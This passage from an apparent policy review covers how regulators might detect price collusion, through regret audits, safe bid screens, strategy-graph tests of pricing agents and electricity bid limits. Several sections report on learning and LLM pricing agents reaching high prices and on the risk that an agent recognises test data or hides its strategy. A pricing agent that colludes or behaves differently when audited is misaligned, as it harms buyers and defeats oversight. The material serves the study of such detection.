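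The leader makes no threats, and the learning program best-responds to what it observes. Neither seller gains by switching to a different program, so the high prices can last. A rule against retaliation would miss this, but the audit would catch the leader, because the leader could earn nearly 1 a round by always charging slightly less than its rival. Its regret is about 0.6, and it can't remove that regret by claiming a different cost, because no cost gives it a reason to charge 0.37 when its rival charges just below 1. A seller that leads by repricing only once a week is harder to catch, because it gives up so little profit.

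Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Hartline (2026) argues in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that it is not, because one of the two sellers does its best in the market it faces. If learning the best response to a rival's fixed pricing counted as collusion, that seller could not avoid colluding. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) acknowledges this distinction but uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome.

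A law that punishes only collusion would not cover the leader, even though buyers still pay 0.74. A law that requires every seller to price competitively would cover the leader, but also a seller who set a high price out of ignorance and never reviewed it. Hartline would regulate both sellers, but admits that this may be difficult in practice. A failed audit is therefore better grounds for an order to change the software than for a penalty designed for price-fixing.

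### When honest bids are noisy

The audit has to tolerate some regret, because real sellers don't price perfectly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, argue that firms could coordinate within this tolerance. They consider auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Public information explains part of each bid, and the rest is random.

If two bidders randomise their bids independently, one will often happen to bid high, which benefits the auctioneer. If both use the same random draw, their bids rise and fall together and the highest bid is lower on average. For two bids uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average highest bid is two-thirds when they are independent and one-half when they are identical. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so checking the level of one bidder's bids cannot detect the difference.

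Calibrated regret is harder to evade, because a bidder that shares a random draw with its rival could earn more by responding to that draw. Xu and colleagues prove that bidders coordinating this way still have some regret. But honest bidders whose bids include independent random variation have regret too, and in simulations the coordinated bidders had no more than the honest ones. An audit lenient enough to pass honest, noisy bidders would then also pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues leave the general version of this claim as a conjecture. The claim also depends on the honest bidders' noise being a real departure from the best response, not a reaction to information that the auditor lacks.

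Two firms might share such a draw unintentionally if they use the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers. When two copies of the same model ran under different prompts, the correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids averaged only 0.053, and between different models it was almost zero. The simulations in which coordinated bidders gained used a coupling of 0.9, so firms that merely bought the same model would probably gain very little. A group that deliberately shared a secret random number could do much better, and an auditor who examined its members one at a time might miss the coordination.

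### Competitive learning creates information

Calibrated regret allows sellers' prices to be correlated, while some proposed laws would ban all exchange of information between sellers' programs. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that these two approaches can conflict.

A correlated equilibrium is called information-value-free if every player could earn just as much by committing to one fixed action. A player's own actions may reveal something about what the others are doing, but knowing it earns the player nothing extra. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. The question is whether learning programs can reach such an equilibrium while keeping their calibrated regret low.

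A small example shows why they might not. A player chooses among three actions for 1,000 rounds. The payoffs depend on a state that the player cannot see in advance:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (first 500 rounds) | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 (last 500 rounds) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For simplicity, suppose the player's program never has any calibrated regret. In the first half it has to play action 1, because state 1 might continue to the end, and it earns 250. When the state changes, action 1 loses 1 a round. After 250 such rounds, the total from action 1 would be down to zero, and any further loss would make the player regret not having played action 3, so it must switch by then. It cannot switch to action 3, because it would regret not playing action 2. It therefore plays action 2 for at least 250 rounds and finishes with at least 250 in total.

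No fixed action would have earned more than zero. The player did better because its switch from action 1 to action 2 followed the change of state, so its own actions carried valuable information about its environment. In the full proof, the environment is another learning program. The proof shows that a program with vanishing calibrated regret cannot always reach an information-value-free equilibrium against a "smooth learner", which shifts only gradually towards a slightly better action. Several standard programs are smooth learners.

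The paper concludes that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices. This is a good argument against requiring pricing programs to behave as if they were statistically independent. But the proof relies on specially constructed games, which the paper acknowledges may not be typical. In some simple pricing games, standard programs converge to a Nash equilibrium, where the exchanged information has no value.

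The result also does not show that competing firms need to share confidential data, because the programs in the proof learn only from their own payoffs. A regulator could therefore forbid a software vendor to pool its customers' private bookings or costs and still let each program learn from its own sales. The researchers favour closer scrutiny of such data sharing.

Anagnostides and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, extend the result beyond smooth learners. They prove that in some games with many players, the number of steps needed to find even an approximate equilibrium of this kind grows exponentially with the number of players, whatever method is used. This holds even if a central coordinator with unlimited computing power runs all the programs.

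They also find that relaxing the standard of competition to vanishing best-in-hindsight regret avoids the problem, because some common programs can meet that standard without generating valuable information. But a colluding seller can also meet it while charging most of its customers 0.66, and it lets a rival lead a learning program into high prices. A regulator therefore cannot, in general, demand both low calibrated regret and learning that creates no valuable information.

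## Can a screen spare honest firms without helping cartels?

A screen is a statistical check on prices or bids that flags firms for investigation. Authorities use screens mainly in public procurement, where firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. But a badly designed screen can make collusion possible among firms that could not otherwise collude, as *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows with a simple example.

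### A test that holds a cartel together

Suppose two firms bid for one contract each round. Neither has any costs, and the buyer will pay at most 1. Both have a discount factor of 0.4, so a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.4 to them now.

If both firms always bid 1, each wins half the time and expects to earn 0.5 a round, which is worth about 0.83 in total. A firm that bids slightly below 1 wins for certain and earns almost 1 at once, which is more than 0.83 even if its rival responds by bidding zero forever. The same is true at any lower price, so the two firms cannot collude, and competition drives the winning bid to zero.

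Suppose a regulator examines the first five rounds for a sudden change in price. This screen is common because prices often change abruptly when a cartel forms or collapses. Both firms fail the screen if every winning bid before some date differs by more than 0.2 from every winning bid after it. Each then pays a penalty of 10 at the end of the fifth round.

The firms can now collude by bidding 1 in the first four rounds and 0.8 in the fifth. If either departs from this plan, both bid zero from then on. A firm that undercuts in the first round still earns almost 1, but the winning bid then drops to zero and both firms fail the test. The penalty of 10 comes four rounds later and is equivalent to losing about 0.26 now, so undercutting is worth only 0.74, compared with 0.82 for keeping to the plan.

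The firms lower their bids in the fifth round because no later round can reveal a price war. If both planned to bid 1, one of them could bid 0.99 instead and still pass the test. At 0.8, they are at the test's limit, so any undercut makes both fail. The buyer pays 4.8 over the five rounds for contracts that would have cost nothing without the test.

Competitive bidding is still possible under this test, since two firms that always bid zero would pass it. But the regulator has given the firms a new way to punish undercutting. A firm that undercuts cannot avoid the penalty by competing honestly afterwards, because its rival's bid of zero is enough to make the price jump.

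### What makes a test safe

Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if each of its bids is a best response in the current auction, given what it knows and how its rivals bid. A test is safe if a competitive firm passes it with probability at least 1 − G(M) when the regulator observes M auctions, where G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows. This must hold whatever the firm's rivals do, and under every combination of costs and information that the regulator considers possible.

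A safe test gives a cartel no new way to threaten its members, because a firm that leaves can bid competitively and expect to pass. Its former partners can still start a price war, as they could without the regulator, but they cannot also make the regulator punish it. A safe test therefore will not keep a firm in the cartel if fear of a price war alone would not have kept it there.

The main theorem is that, as the regulator observes more auctions, any pattern of bidding that firms can sustain under a safe test comes close to one they could have sustained without it. Competitive firms lose almost nothing because they almost never fail the test. The proof assumes that everyone sees the bids after each auction, that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs, and that the true market conditions are among those the regulator considered.

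The theorem does not imply that collusion will fall. Cartels that survive will adjust their bids until they pass, so a safe test should eventually flag almost nobody. A regulator therefore cannot treat a lack of flags as evidence of competition.

Ortner and colleagues do give an example in which a safe test breaks up a cartel. The test flags a firm that loses by a tiny margin too often. Preparing a bid costs money, so a competitive firm bids only if it expects enough profit from winning to cover that cost. If it kept losing narrowly, it could earn more by bidding slightly less. If preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the maximum price, a competitive firm should lose by less than 0.1% of that price in no more than 5% of auctions.

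Two colluding firms that both bid the maximum fail this test. To pass, they have to spread their bids apart by lowering the winning bid, so they earn less. If they were barely patient enough to collude before, the smaller profit no longer outweighs the gain from undercutting, and the cartel collapses. But this affects very few cartels. With bid costs of 2%, the proof covers a range of discount factors less than 0.0001 wide, just above 0.51. More patient firms might space out their bids and keep colluding.

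Many familiar screens are not safe, according to Ortner and colleagues:

| What the screen looks for | Is it safe? |
|---|---|
| A sudden change in winning bids | No, because rivals can start a price war |
| Firms with similar characteristics that bid differently | No, because a competitive firm facing a cartel bids differently from its members |
| Firms that win less often after winning recently | No, because a cartel can vary its bids so that an honest firm shows this pattern |
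| Bids that move together after allowing for known cost differences | Yes, if the remaining cost differences are independent |

An authority can still use an unsafe screen by pairing it with a safe one and flagging only firms that fail both. The combined test is safe because a competitive firm almost never fails the safe screen.

### The missing bids in Japan

In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) studied auctions for Japanese public works contracts, including 7,111 held by cities between 2004 and 2018 and 78,272 held by a national ministry between 2001 and 2006. For every bid, they calculated the gap between it and the lowest rival bid, as a share of the maximum price the buyer would accept. In both sets of data, surprisingly few losing bids were very close to the winning bid.

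A competitive firm would take advantage of such a gap. Suppose a firm bids 100 in each of 100 auctions and wins 20 of them, for a revenue of 2,000. If bids of 105 would also have won all 20, it has given up 100 in revenue. Bidding 100 can be its best response only if bids of 105 would have won 19 auctions or fewer. This holds for any non-negative costs, because winning fewer contracts cannot raise them.

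A competitive firm that raises its bid by 1% must expect to lose at least about 1% of its wins. Like calibrated regret, this test measures forgone profit, but it needs no estimate of the firm's costs.

Chassang and colleagues also examined lower bids. In the city of Tsuchiura, firms won 22.6% of the time, but bids 2% lower would have won 66.2% of the time. A firm would pass up the lower bid only if its cost were at least 97% of its actual bid. But with a margin that thin, it would gain even more by raising its bid slightly, which would hardly have changed its chance of winning. Assuming that bids exceed costs by at least 2.5%, they calculate that no more than 40% of the Tsuchiura bids could have been competitive. Testing only higher bids gives a limit of 87%. The stricter limit depends on the assumption about costs, which is fairly modest.

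Across all the auctions, the test for higher bids detected very little, probably because competitive bids partly filled the gap. The combined test did better on individual firms. Among the 30 most active bidders in each dataset, it found some uncompetitive bidding by 18 firms in the city auctions and 24 in the national ones.

The best evidence that the gap reflects collusion comes from investigations by Japan's competition authority. It accused four groups of firms of rigging the ministry's auctions: suppliers of electric traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and pre-stressed concrete. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared in every group except concrete. Only the concrete firms initially denied the charges, and they seem to have kept colluding for some time. The gap was also much smaller among low bids than among bids close to the maximum price.

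Some innocent explanations fit the gap poorly. If firms rounded their bids, it should appear at every price level, and random mistakes would fill it. But a firm that consistently misjudged its rivals could fail the test without colluding. The method also assumes that winning one contract does not affect the cost of the next, which is doubtful for a builder with a limited number of crews. Chassang and colleagues reply that a full order book raises the cost of taking on more work, which should make a higher bid even more attractive.

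### Who wins when the bids are almost equal

Cartels often take turns winning contracts, or leave each contract to the firm that held it before. Competitive firms can produce the same patterns. A busy builder may bid high because another job would strain its capacity, and the existing supplier of a service may have the lowest costs.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking only at auctions with nearly equal bids. A competitive firm cannot predict its rivals' bids precisely enough to keep winning narrowly. If firms are competing and the two lowest bids are almost equal, each of those two bidders should win about half the time, even if one usually has lower costs. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore have similar amounts of recent work and be equally likely to have held the contract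 before. Unlike the missing-bids test, this one allows a firm's costs to depend on the contracts it has already won.

The researchers first tried the method on a known cartel. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, agreed not to undercut whichever of them already supplied milk to a school district. The cartel broke down in 1983 and 1989. Outside those years, the existing supplier won 86% of the auctions in which only accused dairies bid. It won 81% of the auctions in which none of them bid, so simply counting the existing supplier's wins would hardly have distinguished the cartel from honest firms.

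The close auctions were much more revealing. Among the accused dairies, narrow winners were about 38 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier. The difference is 31 points if the two breakdown years are included. Among the other dairies, it was between 3 and 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The cartel figures come from only about 300 bids and are imprecise, but they match the testimony of the dairies' representatives.

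Kawai and colleagues then studied 11,207 Japanese city auctions, mostly from places where the gap between bids was absent. Narrow winners had won less work in the previous 90 days than narrow losers, which suggests that firms were taking turns. This difference appeared among high bids but not among low ones, as one would expect if collusion raises prices. But narrow winners were also more likely than narrow losers to be the existing supplier, by 26 percentage points among high bids and 32 among low bids. The low-bid figure comes from fewer than 500 bids, but it does not fit the idea that low bids are mostly competitive.

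The method has since found signs of turn-taking in Indonesia. In *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto estimate that at least 3% of auctions there were not competitive.

Another version uses auctions in which all the first bids exceed a secret maximum price and the firms must bid again. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports that in Japan the lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the first bids were almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time. This suggests that the firms had chosen the winner in advance and that the others were not trying to win.

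### Cartels that learn what the screen looks for

The missing bids may be a response to screening. Many authorities look for bids that are suspiciously close together, and a cartel can avoid detection by telling its losers to bid well above the winner. Ortner and colleagues think this may explain the gap in Tsuchiura, though they call the evidence suggestive. Another explanation is that the cartels had someone to coordinate their bids.

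If a cartel spreads its bids out, it risks failing the missing-bids test. If it then fills the gap with losing bids closer to the winning one, the losers appear to be passing up easy chances to win. Each new safe test therefore leaves a cartel fewer bidding patterns that pass. But a well-organised cartel may still find one that passes every test, especially if it accepts a lower price.

The UK's CMA tries to limit this kind of adaptation through secrecy. Its *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) recommends that the government publish screening results but withhold details that could help firms evade screening. Secrecy makes sense for a tool that only produces leads, but it would not work for a permitted region, because firms have to know the limits to stay inside them. A safe test is better suited to publication because cartels could not use it to punish members who leave, though they could still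 use the details to avoid detection.

### How authorities use screens

The CMA built its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT) to search bidding records for suspicious patterns. It announced a trial of the tool in January 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid rigging in public procurement* (2025). The CMA has since run pilots with several public bodies, including the education, justice and welfare departments, and says the pilots have begun to produce enforcement leads.

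The main obstacle is that Britain publishes who won each contract but does not collect the losing bids centrally. Without them, an authority cannot measure how far the winning bid was below the next one, or compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Some departments hold the bids in forms that are hard to analyse, and each department sees only its own contracts, so a cartel that shares out work across several departments may go unnoticed.

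Other countries have gone further. According to the CMA, South Korea has run a screening system since 2006, which now collects data from 1,042 public bodies and has helped identify ten bid-rigging cases in the past eight years. In Brazil, a system called Cérebro prompted an investigation of 14 companies involving more than 500 tenders for public firefighters. In June 2026, Germany's economics ministry adopted a draft law that would let the competition authority screen procurement records without prior suspicion.

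In all these examples, a flag starts an investigation and does not decide the case. Spain reports that its screening models classify at least 90% of cases correctly. The CMA assumes that 2% of spending in Britain is on rigged contracts. Suppose that 2% of contracts were rigged and that a screen were right 90% of the time for both rigged and honest ones. Out of 10,000 contracts, it would flag 180 of the 200 rigged ones and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones. Investigators could work through these 1,160 contracts, but about 84% of them would be honest, so a court should not fine firms on the basis of a flag alone.

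### What a failed test is worth in court

A safe test should produce far fewer false alarms, because competitive bidding cannot explain a failure if the test's assumptions hold. Ortner and colleagues argue that failing a safe test is the kind of evidence beyond parallel conduct that American plaintiffs have needed since *Twombly*.

But this is not enough under *Twombly*, because a plaintiff must also make an agreement plausible. Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot separate express from tacit collusion, and two of them, Chassang and Kawai, wrote in 2025 that suspicious bidding alone often gives no grounds for legal action. A failed test that does not prove an agreement by itself may still support a complaint that has other evidence, help an authority obtain a warrant, or persuade a nervous cartel member to confess in return for leniency.

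A public buyer can also act without going to court, by looking for new bidders or changing the auction rules. Chassang and Kawai suggest hiding the losing bids, so that cartel members cannot easily check whether the others bid as agreed. They also report that when Japan's public works ministry began scoring the quality of proposals as well as their price, winning bids fell, apparently because cartels could no longer be sure that their chosen firm would win.

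### A legal boundary or a reason to investigate?

Unlike the price-jump test, a safe test meets one requirement for a workable legal boundary, because a firm can pass it by competing even if all its rivals collude.

However, passing a safe test should not give a firm immunity. The theorem predicts that surviving cartels will pass, so immunity would protect the cartels that adapted best. An authority would have to remain free to act on a confession or an incriminating email, even if the bids looked normal.

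Treating failure as a violation is easier to defend, but it would punish some firms that had not colluded. A firm could fail because it misjudged its rivals or because its new pricing agent had not yet learned how they bid. For a first failure, as for a failed audit of regret, an order to correct the software would be more suitable than a fine. A regulator could reserve fines for firms that keep failing or are found to have made an agreement.

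Such a rule would be hardest to apply outside auctions. When all the bids are on record, an authority can check whether a slightly different bid would have won. For ordinary retail prices, it would need either an estimate of demand or the kind of random price experiments that Hartline's audit requires. The CMA is already screening for collusion by algorithms as well as bid rigging, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*.

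## Can authorities test the agents themselves?

When prices and bids don't provide enough information, an authority can examine the software that sets them. The permitted region is then a set of pricing rules, not prices. The two sellers could lawfully charge 0.60 and 0.66 if neither program punished price cuts. A program built to punish price cuts would be outside the region even if its current prices were low.

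*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* makes the main proposal for testing the agents themselves. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting, rather than as the high prices that result. Courts ask for evidence of communication because they cannot see a manager's strategy, but a pricing program's strategy is in its software. Harrington would therefore ban pricing programs with certain properties, whether or not the firms had an agreement, and suggests that the FTC could do this under its power over unfair methods of competition. The ban would also answer Judge Breyer's doubts about a remedy, because a programmer can remove rivals' likely reactions from the software's calculations.

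### Reading the code and feeding it prices

How much an inspector can learn from an agent's code depends on the type of program. Some pricing tools have one part that estimates how sales depend on price and another that uses the estimate to pick the most profitable price. A rival's price belongs in the first part because it affects sales. To collude, the tool would also need its second part to account for how the rival will set future prices in response, and an inspector could look for that calculation. An inspector can also read the pricing rule of a small Q-learner, such as the agents Calvano used, by finding the price with the highest estimated value in each of the 225 rows of its table. But an inspector can learn almost nothing about why a large neural network makes its choices by reading its code.

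Harrington therefore expects authorities to rely mostly on running the program. They would hold the demand and cost data fixed, change only the rival's price, and record the response. Suppose an authority tests seller 2's agent by entering a price of 0.60 for seller 1, then a price of 0.52. A competitive agent would lower its price from 0.56 to 0.55, while the colluding agent would lower its price from 0.66 to 0.55, a bigger cut than its rival's. Market records may never show this reaction, because a seller that expects punishment does not cut its price.

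The authority still has to decide how strong a reaction is too strong. Harrington's example of a property to ban is price matching, in which a program changes its price by as much as its rival does. Colluding firms have often used it, while in standard models a competitive firm changes its price by less than its rival does. If seller 1 raises its price from 0.50 to 0.60, seller 2's best response rises by only about 0.01. But a ban on exact matching would be easy to avoid, since a program that follows nine-tenths of every change can also make undercutting unprofitable. The ban would also apply to many small Amazon sellers, whose repricers offer "match the rival" as an ordinary setting. Harrington leaves the actual list of banned properties to further research.

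That research would run many learning programs in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. Researchers would then forbid those properties and run the simulations again, in case the programs found another way to high prices. To compare possible bans, Harrington uses a likelihood ratio:

chance that the ban covers a collusive program / chance that it covers a competitive program

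If a ban covered 80% of collusive programs and 4% of competitive ones, the ratio would be 20. A high ratio is not enough by itself, because a ban that covered 10% of collusive programs and 0.1% of competitive ones would have a ratio of 100 but leave most collusive programs lawful.

Harrington thinks such a ban need not do much harm, because a firm can estimate demand, adjust prices quickly and tailor them to customers without influencing its rivals' future prices. But Brown and MacKay later showed that a fast seller can raise prices just by discouraging slower rivals from undercutting it, so quick price adjustment is a less clear example than he assumed.

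### Mapping every response

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, extend input testing to every possible market situation. An authority switches off learning in both firms' programs, presents them with each situation, and records the prices they choose. Each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so the results form a strategy graph, a map with an arrow from each situation to the next. From any starting point, the arrows eventually lead to a resting point, which is either a pair of prices that repeats or a short cycle of pairs.

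Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, where low is competitive and high is the monopoly price. They remember only the last round, so the map has nine pairs of prices. The table gives three sets of rules and the resulting measurements:

| | Competition | Temporary punishment | Permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next prices after both charged high | Both low | Both high | Both high |
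| Next prices after both charged low | Both low | Both high | Both low |
| Next prices after any other pair | Both low | Both low | Both low |
| Pairs leading straight to the resting point, including itself | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Most routes through one intermediate pair | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Average steps to the resting point | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

With competitive rules, every pair leads straight to low prices. With temporary punishment, an undercut sends both sellers to the low price for one round, and then both return to the high price. All eight routes to the high pair go through the low pair, which makes it a bottleneck. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for such bottlenecks and resting points that few pairs reach directly. They use only the shape of the map, so the authority does not need to know costs, demand or the competitive price.

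With permanent punishment, the map splits into two parts. One contains only the high pair, and the other contains the remaining eight pairs, which lead to low prices. The method measures only the larger part, which looks like competition. Yet this kind of threat kept seller 1 at 0.60 in the original two-seller market. In the three-price game, the method classed 28 equilibria as competitive, but 27 of them contained a permanent punishment. Programs that learned by trial and error rarely ended up with one, but a programmer could easily write one. An authority could find such a punishment by checking the prices at every resting point, though it would then need to know which prices were too high.

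Eschenbaum and Meylahn first compared their measures with profit gain in all 101 equilibria of the three-price game. Bottlenecks had a correlation of 0.94 with profit gain. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 possible prices, varying the discount factor so that some pairs competed and others colluded. The correlation fell to 0.67, so bottlenecks accounted for a little under half of the variation in profit gain. Among the most patient agents, the correlation was 0.73. When those agents had a profit gain above 0.8, typically 223 of the 224 possible routes ran through a single pair of prices.

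These are correlations, and the paper sets no cutoff between passing and failing, so it is not yet known how many honest firms the method would flag or how many colluding ones it would miss. One experiment suggests that false alarms could be common. The researchers took agents that had learned to collude with one partner and paired them with strangers. Collusion mostly broke down, and the average profit gain fell from 0.65 to 0.14, but on average 89 of the 224 routes still ran through one bottleneck. Whether flagging these agents would be a false alarm depends on the law's aim, because buyers were paying nearly competitive prices but the programs still contained parts of the punishments they had learned.

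One seller's result also depends on the other's software. Suppose seller 1 always charges the low price, while seller 2 follows the temporary-punishment rule. Seller 2 then alternates between low and high, and on average 4.5 pairs lead directly to each of the two resting pairs. That is fewer than in any of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, where the minimum was 5. Although seller 1 competes in every round and would pass the bottleneck test, it could fail this one. If the law set a limit on the combined map, a firm's compliance would therefore depend partly on its rivals. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose using the map only to help identify which responses deserve closer investigation, and that seems right.

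### Trials with real customers

In *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) proposes testing agents in the real market under supervision. Regulators call such trials sandboxes, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has used them for new financial products since the 2010s. A firm would apply to the competition authority, hand over technical and economic information, and let its agent serve customers for a limited time. A team of software experts, economists and lawyers would monitor the trial. At the end, the firm would keep, modify or abandon the agent.

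In return, the firm might receive immunity from fines during the trial, and the law might restrict private lawsuits. Van Cleynenbreugel argues that firms may otherwise avoid useful software because they can't tell whether it is legal. He would admit firms that already use pricing software if they have taken steps to comply with the law and nobody has yet assessed the software. The authority would have to set in advance its test methods, the length of the trial and the consequences for liability.

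A trial in a real market avoids the mistakes a simulation may make about customers and rivals, but it could easily miss collusion. A six-month trial, or a trial with only one station, would have found nothing at the German petrol stations, where margins rose only about a year after both local rivals had adopted software. The authority would have to enrol competing firms together and watch them for much longer. If their agents then learned to collude, buyers would pay the higher prices while the firms had immunity, and Van Cleynenbreugel's proposal includes no compensation for the buyers.

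### Can a firm pass the test and still collude?

No authority can test an agent in every situation it will meet. If Calvano's two agents remembered two rounds instead of one, the number of possible histories would rise from 225 to 50,625, and a third firm would raise it to more than 11 million. Harrington replies that an authority interested in reactions to rivals can test an agent by varying only the rivals' prices, under a representative sample of demand conditions. Eschenbaum and Meylahn add that learning programs can't handle so many histories either and will probably use a simplified description of the market, which the authority could also use in its tests. But they warn that a sample may leave out the responses that reveal a punishment.

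A firm might also submit a harmless version of its software, or a program that recognises test data. To guard against this, an authority could replay recorded market data and check that the program produces the prices the firm actually charged. It could also test the live system. Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows the CMA to demand information for its digital markets work. Under *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Act, the CMA can also make a firm vary its usual conduct or "perform a specified demonstration or test". These powers do not extend to ordinary cartel investigations.

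Learning after approval is a more serious problem. Calvano's agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a test on the first day would have found agents that had not yet learned to punish. Harrington suggests that the property being tested may stay stable while the agent makes small adjustments. He also proposes that firms program their agents to test themselves regularly and, where possible, prevent them from adopting prohibited rules. Regular tests seem necessary for any agent that keeps learning, and firms would have to keep dated copies so that an authority could examine the version that set a suspicious price.

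Firms will object that tests expose trade secrets. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method needs no source code or training data, but a complete set of responses is the firm's pricing rule, which its rivals would want. The authority would have to combine the firms' responses itself and show neither firm the other's. Publishing the responses could also help firms coordinate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite a law firm's advice that regulators might treat public details of a pricing algorithm as communication with competitors.

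Even a perfect test for punishment would miss agents that keep prices high without punishment, such as the leader that never reacts in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model. *Learning to Charge More* makes this objection to Harrington's definition. Harrington would not call such pricing collusion, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes Abada and co-authors' reply that the harm comes from the prices, whatever rule produced them. A ban on punishment could remove one cause of high prices, but to stop the others, a regulator would also need to limit price levels or forgone profit.

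### When the agent runs on a written prompt

A language-model agent's written prompt may reveal little about how the agent will set prices, even though it gives authorities something to inspect. Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first included an instruction to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

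An inspector would have no obvious reason to object to either prompt. The second gave the model no new information, because agents given the first prompt also answered, when asked, that undercutting usually sells more. The main results still held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Running the agent is more informative than reading its prompt. Fish and colleagues could return a session to an earlier round, change one thing and continue from there. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set substantially higher prices. An authority could insert a rival's price cut in the same way and compare what happens with and without it. Asking the model for its strategy is not enough, since models answer such questions unreliably. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found with nine models that reading the model's reasoning is not enough either.

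A regulator could instead prescribe part of the prompt. When Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell below the competitive level and almost to cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. The experiments differ in several ways, but a regulator has little reason from them to expect a standard sentence to have the same effect everywhere. Keppo and colleagues think checking firms' prompts is impractical for now.

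Test results also depend on the supplier's choice of model. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced less monopoly-like results than GPT-4 had with the prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Keppo and colleagues found a 22% markup over the competitive price among identical agents using DeepSeek-R1, and a 57% markup with a recent closed-source model. A test result therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and data tested. If the supplier withdraws that version, the firm can no longer use the agent that passed. An update could also change the behaviour of many competing sellers' agents at once.

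An authority also cannot draw a complete strategy graph for such an agent. The four agents in Lee's market could each see the last 20 rounds of prices. With just 15 possible prices, that allows about 10⁹⁴ histories, and a language model may respond differently to the same history each time. A more realistic rule would require firms to record the model version, prompt and market data behind each price, and to repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the model or prompt changed. Model suppliers could run some of these tests before releasing an update, but they would not know how each seller had worded its prompt.

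## What happened where electricity regulators set permitted bids?

Wholesale electricity markets have the closest thing to a working permitted region. In much of the United States, power plant owners bid to supply electricity, and the grid operator compares each bid with an estimate of what it would have been under competition. The operator does not have to find an agreement between owners or inspect the software that chose the bid. But the general limits are wide enough that an owner can raise prices considerably while staying inside them.

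Each power plant owner states how much electricity a plant can supply and at what price per megawatt-hour (MWh). An average American home uses a little less than one MWh in a month. The grid operator accepts the cheapest bids until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive accepted bid sets the price that every accepted plant receives. A small owner therefore does best by bidding roughly its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A higher bid would rarely raise the price, but it could leave the plant idle when running would have been profitable.

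An owner of several plants can sometimes earn more by bidding one of them so high that it goes unused, which economists call economic withholding. Suppose one owner has a 500-megawatt plant with a cost of $20 per MWh and a 100-megawatt plant with a cost of $40. If the owner bids both at cost, a rival's plant sets the price at $50 and the owner earns $16,000 an hour. If the owner bids the smaller plant at $150 instead, the operator has to use another rival's plant, which sets the price at $60. The smaller plant stands idle, but the larger one now earns $20,000 an hour.

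One owner can do this alone, and bid limits exist mainly to prevent that. But the operator checks bids regardless of the reason for them, so the same limits would apply to two pricing agents that had learned to bid high by watching each other.

### Estimating what a plant would bid

A plant's reference level is the estimate of its competitive bid. The rules of New York's grid operator, NYISO, list several ways to calculate it, in order of preference (*Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*).

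NYISO starts with the bids it has accepted from the plant over the past 90 days. It uses only competitive periods, leaves out nights, weekends and holidays, and adjusts for changes in fuel prices. The reference level is the lower of the mean and the median of these bids. If a plant's accepted bids were $18, $20, $20, $21 and $41, the mean would be $24 and the median $20, so the reference level would be $20 and the $41 bid would not raise it.

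If a plant has too few accepted bids, NYISO averages the market price at the plant's location over the lowest-priced half of the hours in which the plant ran. A plant that kept running at those prices was probably covering its costs. If that method doesn't work, NYISO agrees on a level with the owner, who has to supply cost data before making the bid. As a last resort, NYISO makes its own estimate or uses competitive bids from similar plants.

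All these methods are meant to estimate marginal cost, which can include more than fuel. A battery that sells its energy at noon cannot sell the same energy in the evening, so NYISO can count the lost evening profit as a cost.

An owner could try to raise its reference level by bidding a little more each month. The rules make this harder, because a bid counts only if NYISO accepted it in a competitive period, when an expensive plant would often lose to a rival. NYISO can also leave out bids that would move the reference level far from marginal cost. In New England, under ISO-NE's *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025), a cost-based figure similarly overrides the plant's own history in some cases.

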